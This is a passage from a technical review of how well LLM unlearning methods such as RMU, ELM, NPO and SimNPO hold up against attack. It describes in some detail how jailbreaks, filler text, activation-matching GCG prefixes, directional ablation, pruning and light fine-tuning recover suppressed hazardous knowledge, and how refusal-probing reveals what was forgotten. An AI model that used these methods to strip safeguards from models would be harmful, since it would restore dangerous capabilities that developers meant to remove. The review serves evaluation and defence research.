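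ELM lowered every tested model's accuracy on WMDP biology to between 29.7% and 33.7%. Gandikota and colleagues also report that models write more fluently about erased topics after ELM than after RMU, but their evidence is mixed. They scored fluency by how hard the text was for another model to predict, with lower scores counting as more fluent. On Zephyr-7B, ELM scored 10.9 and RMU 24.8. But on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, RMU scored 3.0, better than both ELM at 7.4 and the original model at 3.6. RMU had removed less knowledge from that model, which may explain part of the reversal. The measure is also doubtful, because repetitive text is easy to predict without being good.

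### What RMU leaves in place

If RMU's forget loss trains the model to add a large vector to its activations on hazardous text, deleting that vector might undo the unlearning. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tried this on Zephyr-7B in 2024, and Łucki and colleagues later built on their experiment.

Researchers compared the last-token activations of the original model and the RMU version on hazardous prompts. They began to differ sharply at layer 8, where RMU's training had applied its losses, and those of the RMU model suddenly became much larger there. In effect, RMU was adding a large amount of noise to the residual stream on these prompts.

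Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of the noise with difference-in-means, this time subtracting one model's average activation from the other's on the same prompts. They found one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity and removed both with directional ablation. The model wrote coherent text again, and its activations moved most of the way back to the original's. Ablation also closed about 71% of the gap between its WMDP score and the original's in biology, and 45% in cybersecurity.

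They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, which hides knowledge that the model still has. It also has a deeper part, which is whatever kept the scores below the original level after the noise was gone. The repaired model could write fluently about a hazardous question and still get the answer wrong.

They proposed an explanation for the deeper part based on how RMU changes individual neurons. A neuron's input weights determine when it becomes active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. RMU had changed only output weights, so neurons that respond to hazardous text may have begun adding noise instead of useful information. Deleting the noise would then not bring the information back. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

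The unexplained loss of accuracy may instead have come partly from an incomplete repair. When Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer, biology accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. They report 54.2% for Arditi and Chughtai's version. If RMU had destroyed the neurons' contributions, deleting directions should not have restored the full score. In biology, then, most of what looked like deeper unlearning was probably suppression too. Their main results do not cover cybersecurity, where the unexplained loss was larger.

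The noise also casts doubt on an early sign that RMU removes knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick out the correct WMDP answer from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But because the classifiers used only activations, the noise could have made them fail even if the weights of later layers still stored the knowledge.

The methods differ in what they train the model to do, and therefore in what a user sees after asking about a protected topic:

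| Method | What training changes | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Mainly the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens | A refusal |
| RMU | Activations on hazardous text, which it pushes towards a fixed random vector | Gibberish |
| Representation rerouting | Activations on harmful answers, which it turns at right angles to the originals | A refusal, or an answer that breaks down into gibberish |
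| Gradient difference | The probability of forget-set answers, which it lowers without limit while training on the retain set | Gibberish or repeated words if training runs too long |
| NPO with a retain loss | The probability of forget-set answers, which it lowers more and more gently | A fluent wrong answer |
| ELM | Next-token probabilities on hazardous text, which it shifts from an expert's towards a novice's | Mostly fluent text without the expert knowledge |

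## Which prompts bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge?

An attacker needs a model's weights to delete RMU's noise from its activations. An attacker with only a chat window has to find a prompt that gets a correct answer out of the unlearned model. How hard this is depends heavily on the unlearning method. Adding a passage of irrelevant Hindi to the prompt undoes most of ELM's effect, but hand-written prompts have recovered little from RMU.

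### Rephrasing, translation and solved examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested simple changes of wording on Zephyr-7B and the chat version of Llama 3 8B after unlearning hazardous knowledge from each model with either RMU or LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. They translated the WMDP questions into 11 languages, rewrote them as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms with everyday words, and put filler text before them. In other tests, they placed five solved questions on an unrelated subject before the real one (five-shot prompting).

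Doshi and Stickland report that such prompts can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The figure comes from a Llama model unlearned with LLMU, whose biology accuracy rose from 3.0% to 37.4% when the questions were translated into Hindi. But guessing would score 25%, so ignorance alone cannot explain the 3.0%. Doshi and Stickland counted every reply without a valid answer as wrong, and judging by their figures, this model answered only about 5% of the untranslated questions. Scoring each unanswered question at 25%, as if the model had guessed, helps separate regained knowledge from a regained ability to pick an option.

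| WMDP biology, before → after the most effective prompt | Non-answers count as wrong | Non-answers count as guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU on Llama 3 8B | 3.0% → 37.4% | 27% → 43% |
| LLMU on Zephyr-7B | 18.5% → 25.4% | 37% → 31% |
| RMU on Llama 3 8B | 10.8% → 21.3% | 27% → 29% |
| RMU on Zephyr-7B | 14.6% → 29.3% | 30% → 31% |

Only LLMU on Llama shows a clear recovery, closing about 37% of the gap to the original model's 71.0%. RMU's scores doubled under the original counting but barely changed under the adjusted one, so the prompts mostly got the RMU models to choose an option. The adjustment may slightly understate the attacks' effect, because Doshi and Stickland used the unadjusted score to pick the most effective prompt.

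Solved examples worked better on models trained to unlearn all of biology using Wikipedia articles. Five solved college chemistry questions raised the LLMU version of Llama's score on general biology questions from 11.7% to 39.6%, or from about 32% to 49% after the same adjustment. The model answered three times as many questions and got a slightly larger share of its answers right, so it must have known many of the answers it had been failing to give.

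### Irrelevant Hindi text

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They used WMDP biology questions and scored the models in three ways. The output score grades the letter the model writes and gives 25% credit for any reply that isn't one of the four letters. The logit score grades whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. For the third measure, they used probes, small classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the residual stream at each layer.

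RMU and ELM both lowered Zephyr-7B's output score from 66.5% to about 30%, but in different ways. The RMU model replied with a valid letter on only 40% of questions, and about 40% of those replies were correct. On the remaining questions, its most likely letter was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. RMU's effect was therefore uneven, and the model kept some knowledge on the questions it could still answer in the right format. The ELM model gave a valid letter more than 90% of the time but was usually wrong.

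Placing a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi before the English question raised ELM's accuracy to 57.3%, closing about 75% of the gap. The answers were also detectable with the probes when the Hindi was included. In further runs scored by logits, the same text raised ELM's accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% on Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% on the base version of Llama 3 8B. RMU's accuracy on Zephyr fell from 30.7% to 30.1%.

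Jang and colleagues do not know why the Hindi text works, but suggest that the way it splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression. Translating the whole question into Hindi, French or German left ELM at 29% to 30%, so the question's language seems not to matter much. English and Latin filler raised it to about 40%, so some of the effect comes from having any unrelated text in front. Hindi usually takes many more tokens than English to say the same thing, so the filler's length could explain part of the difference. The experiment does not show whether it does, because it did not compare fillers with equal numbers of tokens.

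None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. General damage to the model may partly explain this for some of them. RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful text, scored only 37% on a 100-question sample of MMLU, whereas ELM on the same Llama model scored 58%. Representation rerouting resisted the prompts and still scored 59%.

Jang and colleagues found that the prompts they tried did not bring back the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, but this does not establish their claim that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Łucki and colleagues had recovered the knowledge by deleting the noise RMU adds, and that noise may also have hidden the knowledge from the probes.

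### Jailbreaks against five unlearning methods

In August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* introduced WMDP++, a benchmark that adds jailbreaks, in-context examples and a set of safe questions to WMDP. It covers RMU, ELM, NPO and two newer methods, SimNPO and OrthoGrad. SimNPO simplifies NPO by not comparing the model with its original version during training. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that would affect what the model learned from the retain set.

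The benchmark includes three jailbreaks. Dialogue injection places the question after an invented conversation in which the assistant has already promised to comply with everything. Crescendo leads up to the question over four earlier turns. The third attack adapts GCG, which normally searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing to help. An unlearned model may agree and still give the wrong answer, so Łucki and colleagues designed this version to search for a prefix that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original. The search requires the weights of both models.

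The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions asked directly and under the most effective of the three attacks. The original models scored 69.1% (Llama) and 65.9% (Zephyr).

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0% → 28.1% (GCG) | 31.7% → 36.4% (GCG) |
| ELM | 33.2% → 49.1% (GCG) | 26.6% → 54.1% (Crescendo) |
| NPO | 29.5% → 54.2% (GCG) | 25.3% → 51.7% (GCG) |
| SimNPO | 26.1% → 60.1% (GCG) | 45.6% → 41.4% (GCG) |
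| OrthoGrad | 27.4% → 62.5% (GCG) | 30.7% → 47.4% (GCG) |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO look almost equally good under direct questions, so a developer who relied on the standard WMDP score would have no reason to prefer either. But GCG recovered 7% of the gap for RMU and 79% for SimNPO. In cybersecurity, where the original Llama scored only 44.4%, GCG raised SimNPO's score from 27.6% to 38.7% and did not change RMU's.

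Some of the gain from GCG could come from fitting the prefix to the test. The search used WMDP questions that the original model got right and the unlearned model got wrong, and the test covered the whole WMDP subset, including those questions. However, three attacks give only a lower bound on what a better search might recover.

Dialogue injection and Crescendo recovered almost nothing from the Llama models. Both techniques make a model more likely to comply with a request, which has no direct effect on a test that takes the model's most likely letter as its answer. SimNPO and OrthoGrad scored about 24.7% under both attacks. SimNPO scored exactly 24.67% each time, which suggests that the model was choosing the same letter for every question. That score is a poor measure of how much knowledge the model retained, because the same model scored 60.1% under GCG.

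Results also depend on the attacker's access. The benchmark's headline measure takes the best result from three attacks, even though one requires both sets of weights and the other two require only chat access. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, instead reports access, number of queries and success separately for each attack. When the three attacks are separated in this way, SimNPO on Llama was weak against an attacker with the weights but resisted the two chat attacks.

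ELM on Zephyr is the main exception. Crescendo raised its biology accuracy to 54.1%, and dialogue injection raised it to 45.8%. Solved examples also raised it, to 55.8% when they were general biology questions from MMLU but only to 39.7% when they came from WMDP itself. The WMDP examples are closer to the test, so they should have helped more if the examples were supplying the answers. On Llama, the MMLU examples raised ELM only from 33.2% to 39.1%, and they did not help any other method on either model.

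Jang and colleagues had found five-shot prompting ineffective against ELM on Zephyr. They used only WMDP biology questions as examples, the kind that helped least in WMDP++, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two studies suggest that ELM's suppression on Zephyr weakens when enough other text comes before the question. The amount of preceding text cannot fully explain ELM's results in general, though, because Hindi filler worked on Llama and the two conversational jailbreaks did not.

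The benchmark leaves out PAIR because the model writing the prompts gave away answers. It sometimes stated the correct answer in its introduction to the question, which the researchers could detect. But it also hinted at the right option, and they found no reliable way to exclude those hints. Jailbreak researchers rarely face this problem, since there is no doubt that a refusing model has the knowledge.

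### What RMU's robustness costs

RMU resisted the attacks best, but it also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. WMDP++ measures this damage with boundary questions, which cover safe material (such as how diagnostic tests work) that is close to the hazardous topics. GPT-5.2 sorted the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and wrote four safe questions for each category, making 100 on biology and 100 on cybersecurity.

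On the biology set, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 26% after RMU, about the level of guessing. Its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%, so the damage went well beyond biology. Zephyr's MMLU score dropped by only about one point, but its accuracy on the boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%, so a general exam can miss most of the harm to neighbouring topics.

The other methods did similar damage. On Llama, accuracy on the boundary questions fell to 48% with ELM, 38% with OrthoGrad, 36% with NPO and 29% with SimNPO. RMU's poor score therefore cannot fully explain its robustness, since SimNPO removed nearly as much safe knowledge and GCG still recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

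The boundary questions are probably easier than their "PhD-level" label suggests, because the original Llama answered all the biology ones correctly but only 69.1% of the biology questions in WMDP. A human expert checked the cybersecurity boundary questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Even so, a few faulty questions can't explain losses of 50 points or more.

Some of the safe knowledge that seemed lost was also only suppressed. ELM on Zephyr scored 28% on the biology boundary questions when asked directly, but 93% when the prompt included solved examples of the same kind. With the same examples, the other four methods all scored 25%, although RMU and SimNPO had scored 47% and 67% without them.

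### Questions about real and invented people

Multiple-choice tests show whether a model can recognise an answer. Other studies ask the model to write the answer itself, usually about a person it should have forgotten. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the RWKU benchmark as covering 200 real people and including nine kinds of jailbreak-style question, such as role-play, synonyms and questions in other languages. *CAP* (2026) reports that unlearning methods that change a model's weights are vulnerable to these prompts.

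In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues replaced the hand-written prompts with an automated search. They used NPO to make ten copies of Llama 3 8B each forget a different person. They then used GCG's loss to search for a single suffix that would work on many questions, with the known correct answer as the target instead of an agreeable opening. They compared this with prefix injection, the most effective of RWKU's nine hand-written attacks according to the paper's 2024 version.

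The paper reports that suffixes recovered unlearned knowledge in 54% of questions, but most of that knowledge also appeared without a suffix. The underlying score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply, and it was already high with no attack. The largest gain from adding a suffix was 15.25%.

More importantly, suffixes optimised on the original model worked nearly as well as those optimised on the unlearned one, so an attacker could prepare a suffix on a public model and use it against a private, unlearned copy. Yuan and colleagues also trained suffixes on questions about entirely different people. These suffixes are unlikely to have contained the answers, and they worked less well but still beat the hand-written attack.

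In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026), Cong, Song and colleagues tested prompts that give the model true facts about the forgotten person. They used 40 questions about invented authors from TOFU. One attack put two other questions about the same author, with correct answers, before the real question. In the other, the user shared two facts about the author in the first turn and asked for a third in the second. The score again measures overlap with the correct answer.

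| Model | Two solved questions first | Two-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.509 | 0.529 |
| Never trained on these authors | 0.411 | 0.429 |
| Gradient difference | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| NPO | 0.312 | 0.266 |
| SimNPO | 0.486 | 0.544 |

The two-turn conversation completely undid SimNPO's unlearning, with the model scoring slightly above the original. SimNPO also scored slightly higher on a stricter measure, which counts matching runs of four words, at 0.248 compared with 0.244 for the original and 0.120 for the model that had never seen the authors.

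That last model scored above 0.4 without any knowledge of the authors, because a plausible reply shares many words with the correct one. A score of 0.43 therefore does not indicate a leak. By the classical definition of unlearning, the best score is the one closest to the untrained model's, although Cong and colleagues treat lower scores as better. In the two-turn test, gradient difference matches the untrained model's score almost exactly, while NPO falls well below it. This suggests that NPO suppresses even wording that a model without this knowledge would produce.

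Some prompts bring back unlearned knowledge without the attacker supplying any facts. Cong and colleagues describe two examples. One prompt paraphrased a question, and the other identified an author only by genre, a parent's profession and the language of the books. Both brought back the forgotten name from models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU and SimNPO. Two examples are too few to show how often such prompts work, but they do show that RMU can fail on a plain question outside WMDP.

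### Finding out what was unlearned

All of these attackers already know what to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also discover what a developer tried to hide. Some unlearning methods make the model decline questions from the forget set, and an unusual refusal reveals the topic. If a medical assistant answers questions about a patient but refuses only those about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that the patient has HIV.

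The attacker starts with questions the model still answers and splits them into names and question templates, such as "Where was [name] born?" A program combines names with templates, sends the questions and scores each reply for signs of refusal. It keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. A refusal makes the name more suspicious, but a template that draws refusals for many names counts for less. The program uses these estimates to choose its next questions, then retests the leading names. Finally, it puts the identified name into every template and keeps the questions the model refuses.

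Au and colleagues tested the attack on three models, three datasets and three unlearning methods, including NPO. When a model had unlearned one person or one pair of entities, the attack identified the target in every run. It recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the dataset. The models also refused some related questions, so only 58% to 68% of the questions the attack returned were in the forget set. On TOFU, it needed at most 5,000 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations.

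Suppressing the answers more thoroughly did not stop the attack from discovering the forgotten questions. On one dataset, NPO models revealed none of the wording of the forgotten answers, yet the attack reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions. The attack requires the forgotten name to appear in material the model still answers questions about, so it would not find a person whom the developer had removed entirely. The datasets also use regular question patterns, which make templates easier to build than for real conversations.

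### Which jailbreaks carry over

Role-play and similar framings have the weakest evidence behind them. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Gemma model whose hazardous knowledge had been suppressed by adjusting its activations as it ran. Its accuracy rose from 29.9% on the standard WMDP cybersecurity questions to between 33% and 42% when they were rewritten as role-play, stories, hypothetical scenarios and commands to ignore earlier instructions. But the top of that range exceeds the 37.6% that the original model scored on the standard questions, so some of the rewritten ones were probably easier. RMU, which changes the weights, averaged below 28% on the rewritten questions, close to its 27.1% on the standard ones.

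| Technique | Effect on unlearned models |
|---|---|
| GCG | Carries over to four of the five methods on Llama 3 8B, once the search has a new target |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Carry over to ELM on Zephyr-7B and LLMU on Llama, but not to most other methods |
| Crescendo and dialogue injection | Carry over strongly only to ELM on Zephyr-7B |
| Translation | Clearly restores knowledge with LLMU on Llama, but otherwise mostly changes how often the model picks an option |
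| Role-play and instruction override | Unclear on WMDP, because the rewritten questions may be easier |
| PAIR | Hard to test, because the attacker model gives away answers |
| Irrelevant filler text | Restores most of what ELM suppressed, with no clever framing or search |
| True facts about the forgotten subject | Specific to unlearning, and fully undoes SimNPO on invented authors |
| Searching for unusual refusals | Specific to unlearning, and reveals the topic rather than the answer |

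Filler text is the most surprising of these prompts, because it gives the model no reason to comply and does not disguise the question. When Arditi and colleagues tried a random string on Qwen 1.8B, it did not weaken the refusal direction. A developer who tested ELM on Llama only with Crescendo and dialogue injection would have missed the leak that a paragraph of Hindi produced.

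## What happens when refusal and unlearning face the same attacks?

Most jailbreak and unlearning studies attack different models and score them in different ways, but two studies compared refusal and unlearning more directly. Łucki and colleagues gave copies of one model different protections and attacked them all. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on dozens of unlearned models and on a smaller group of models trained to refuse.

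### Three protections on one model

Łucki and colleagues compared three protected copies of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They trained the second with NPO and a retain loss, and the third with DPO, as an example of ordinary safety training. The DPO copy learned to refuse only questions on the WMDP topics, so that all three protections covered the same material.

The table shows each copy's accuracy on WMDP biology, with the gap recovered in brackets. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

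| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Directional ablation at every layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
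| Reading answers from earlier layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |

Under every attack except the last, RMU was the easiest protection to undo, NPO was the hardest, and refusal training fell between them. Choosing unlearning over refusal training for this model could therefore have made the knowledge easier or harder to recover, depending on the unlearning method. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, still calls their work the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of leading unlearning methods.

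The optimised prefix comes from the activation-matching version of GCG, which Łucki and colleagues call enhanced GCG. In simplified form, the search looks for the prefix $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \frac{1}{|L|\,n}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|a_l(t_i \mid s, q) - a^0_l(t_i \mid s, q)\right\|^2$$

Here $a$ and $a^0$ are the activations of the protected and original models, $q$ is a question, $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are tokens from the original model's answer, and $L$ is the set of layers under attack. A low loss means the protected model processes the answer much as the original would. The team optimised each prefix on only six WMDP questions and tested it on the whole biology set.

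Pruning deletes individual weights. The team looked for weights that mattered when a protected model processed hazardous text but not when it answered general exam questions. Deleting 0.9% of the weights was enough for RMU, compared with 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Deleting weights is very unlikely to add knowledge of biology, so these gains probably came from knowledge the models still had.

RMU's 62.4% result came from fine-tuning on five samples of the forget set, which covers the hazardous topics. Its 61.6% result came from fine-tuning on ten samples of the retain set, which is general biology and shares no documents with the forget set. The second result is stronger evidence of suppression because the training text contained little information relevant to the test questions. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three copies recovered fully.

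### How firm is the ranking?

Whether refusal training (DPO) ranks in the middle depends on details of the test. The main results used plain text. With the chat template, the prefix recovered 62% of the gap for RMU, 55% for NPO and 53% for DPO. Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples undid DPO slightly more completely than RMU.

The results also depend on whether the attacker has the original model, which the ablation in the table used to find the directions to delete. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the protected model alone, their best results recovered about 77% of the gap for DPO, 72% for RMU and 57% for NPO. An attacker without the original model would therefore have found refusal training the easiest to undo.

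In cybersecurity, the prefix recovered about 51% of the gap for RMU, 43% for NPO and 35% for DPO. These figures are less reliable because the protections had lowered accuracy by only 9 to 15 points.

NPO was harder to undo than RMU in all of these tests, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in it. But some of its apparent robustness may come from attacks damaging the model's general ability, which may prevent it from using the knowledge it regains. Ablation lowered the NPO copy's score on MMLU, the general exam, from 52.1% to 45.6%, while RMU's barely changed. The full recovery after 1,000 retain-set samples also suggests that much of the knowledge NPO hid remained in the model.

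The refusal baseline has a similar weakness. DPO lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 49.7%, a larger loss than either unlearning method caused. A commercial developer would probably reject refusal training that did this much damage, so the DPO model may not represent safety training in general.

### Where the protections differ

The last attack in the table uses the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. On the DPO copy, this recovered more than half of the gap, because earlier layers still computed the answer and later layers kept it out of the output. On the RMU copy, the logit lens did little better than guessing at any layer.

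Ablation also showed where each protection acts. RMU training had applied its changes at layers 5 to 7, and deleting the directions at those three layers alone restored all the lost accuracy. For NPO and DPO, deleting a direction at any one layer raised accuracy to 38% at most, so their effects were spread through the model. In this respect, NPO was closer to refusal training than to RMU. This may be because NPO's loss derives from DPO's and the team trained both on multiple-choice questions, whereas they trained RMU on ordinary documents.

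Refusal and unlearning differ most clearly in how models respond to simple jailbreaks. In early, informal trials on a model unlearned with RMU, Łucki and colleagues paraphrased questions, translated them into less common languages, added harmful examples to the prompt and altered the chat formatting. None of these made the RMU model much more responsive. When they prefilled the first part of a correct answer, at various lengths, the model still continued with gibberish.

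Prefilling works well against ordinary safety training, which mostly affects an answer's opening tokens. But RMU adds noise whenever it detects hazardous content, even in text the attacker wrote. In one question that Łucki and colleagues examined, the noise appeared at the first hazardous word and affected nearly every token after it. Even a question about protecting oneself from bacteria got an answer that began sensibly and then broke down.

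The team gave no scores for these trials and did not report running them on its DPO copy. The contrast with safety training therefore relies on experiments with different models. Still, it fits what the two methods do inside a model, and it explains why a developer who tried only ordinary jailbreaks would overestimate RMU's robustness.

### Eleven attacks on 74 models

Che and colleagues tested many more models, 65 in total. They applied eight unlearning methods to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one public model. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, including GCG, a version of PAIR and a hand-written introduction. Each prompt attack had to work on many questions at once, which made it harder for the attack itself to supply the answers. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one pruned its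 weights and three fine-tuned it.

The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for six of the methods. Each method is represented by the version that best combined forgetting with general ability. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
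| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered at least 70% of the gap for every method except TAR, while prompts recovered no more than 30%. Some of the gain from prompts may not be recovered knowledge, because the best prompt attack also raised the original model's score by five points. TAR resisted tampering, but it damaged the model's fluency so much that its robustness has little practical value. On a test of long answers scored from 0 to 1, the TAR model scored 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original.

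The paper's main result is that 16 fine-tuning steps, or updates to the weights, can easily undo leading unlearning methods. Some of its runs used 25 or 50 steps, but the main claim does not depend on them. A single update on 64 samples of non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues then asked whether a model that is weak against one attack tends to be weak against others. They tabulated how much accuracy each attack restored in each model. Using principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns in data, they found that three patterns explained 89% of the variation. They took this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

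Some of that overlap would appear even if the mechanisms were unrelated. The 65 models are mostly successive versions from eight training runs, and when an early version has lost little knowledge, no attack can restore much. The team gave more weight to the better-unlearned models, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Several attacks were also similar, and the results of the prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97.

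Developers can use tampering attacks such as fine-tuning to get a cautious, though not guaranteed, upper estimate of what untried prompt attacks could recover. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much accuracy as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

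Predicting the exact damage was harder. Adding tampering results to a statistical model of the worst prompt attack modestly improved its predictions, from r = 0.77 to 0.83 when it used four attacks, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack. The accuracy that tampering restored on WMDP was also mostly a poor predictor of how well the models did on the institute's own biology test.

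The refusal experiments were much smaller. Che and colleagues tested nine existing variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. They measured harmful answers with StrongREJECT instead of accuracy with WMDP. Tampering worked on all eight refusing models, and fine-tuning again did at least as well as the five prompt attacks on each.

Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but with only nine models, eight patterns would explain all of it regardless of the attacks' results. Tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks, which is unsurprising with so few models, but it did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack.

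Fine-tuning exceeded nearly every prompt attack on the unlearned models, but it did not generally exceed Cascade on the refusing models. A good conversational attack can apparently do about as much to a refusing model as changing its weights. The team did not run Cascade on the unlearned models.

The results show that refusal and unlearning are both weak against fine-tuning. Che and colleagues analysed the two groups of models separately and used different measures, so the results cannot establish that the underlying weakness is the same.

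### Fine-tuning on harmless text

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers is an obvious way to make it harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless text is a better test of whether a protection is superficial, and it also matters to ordinary customers who adapt a model for their own work.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, applied this test to unlearning. They had GPT-4 write general background on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions, with instructions to leave out the answers. They then fine-tuned unlearned models on this text and asked them 70 questions without answer options. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered this to 1.27, and the fine-tuning raised it to 6.2. With NPO, the score fell to 1.29 and then rose to 4.97.

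The effect of the text depended on its content. In a multiple-choice test of a model unlearned with gradient ascent, related English text raised accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8%, and related German text raised it to 43.8%. Gibberish left accuracy almost unchanged at 25.1%.

Hu and colleagues illustrated a possible mechanism with lists of common names. They trained a model to memorise lists in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, made it unlearn them, then fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the new training text never included that name. After 17 updates, this worked every time if the original lists contained the pair seven times, 23% of the time if they contained it three times, and never if they contained it once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them, so restoring one brought back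 the other.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that such recovery depends more on similar sentence structure than on a shared topic, because familiar sentence patterns reactivate the forgotten content. The comparison with gibberish cannot separate the two explanations, since gibberish shares neither topic nor structure with the forgotten material. The German result somewhat supports the topic explanation, because the recovery was nearly as large in another language.

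Methods also differ in which harmless text undoes them. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the sentiment of film reviews. RMU held up much better than NPO after this training, but NPO did slightly better when the training text came from the unlearned subject. The ten samples that Łucki and colleagues used to undo RMU were biology papers, which were harmless but closely related to what RMU had hidden.

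Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, even when the data doesn't concern a dangerous subject. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) greatly weakened refusal in 16 models with specially prepared harmless examples in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. Ordinary harmless examples usually weakened it much less. In *TamperBench*, which covers 21 open-weight models, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, but less so than malicious fine-tuning. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

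The difference probably arises because refusal applies across subjects, so training on almost anything can disturb it. Unlearned knowledge belongs to one subject, and text related to that subject is more likely than other text to bring it back.

The comparison by Łucki and colleagues does not settle this, because they fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary documents but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice questions may have taught the DPO model to pick an option again, which is nearly all the test required.

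### Why RMU looks fragile in one study and sturdy in others

Łucki and colleagues recovered 70% of RMU's gap with an optimised prefix. But the prompts that Jang and colleagues tried recovered almost nothing, and Che and colleagues' best prompt attack recovered 18%. Most puzzlingly, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reran the prefix attack on an RMU version of the same Zephyr model and recovered only 14%.

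The attack's objective explains some of the disagreement. Ordinary GCG tries to make the model start its answer in a chosen way, but the prefilling trials showed that even a correct start does not help against RMU. This probably explains why Li and colleagues got only gibberish in their early test. To succeed against RMU, a prompt has to stop the noise from appearing at all.

A second experiment by Łucki and colleagues supports this. They had noticed that RMU reacts strongly to particular words. Inserting stray characters into questions at regular intervals barely changed its WMDP score. But when they used the model's activations to choose where to make small changes, RMU scored within 2.2 points of the original model, which was given the same altered questions.

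Results also depend on how much effort goes into the attack. Che and colleagues gave GCG between 10 and 50 updates and at most 25,600 runs of the model, about a tenth of the usual compute for a GCG attack. Łucki and colleagues reused prefixes from easier questions as starting points for harder ones and collected at least 24 prefixes, which varied widely in quality. A team that stopped after a few poor prefixes could easily conclude that RMU was robust.

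Neither explanation fully accounts for the failed rerun, which used the published code and also matched activations at layers 5 to 7. One difference is a penalty on unnatural text, which *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* lists among its settings and Łucki and colleagues had dropped. The penalty would limit the strings the search could use, but the same settings recovered about 65% of NPO's gap on Zephyr, so it did not make the search weak in general.

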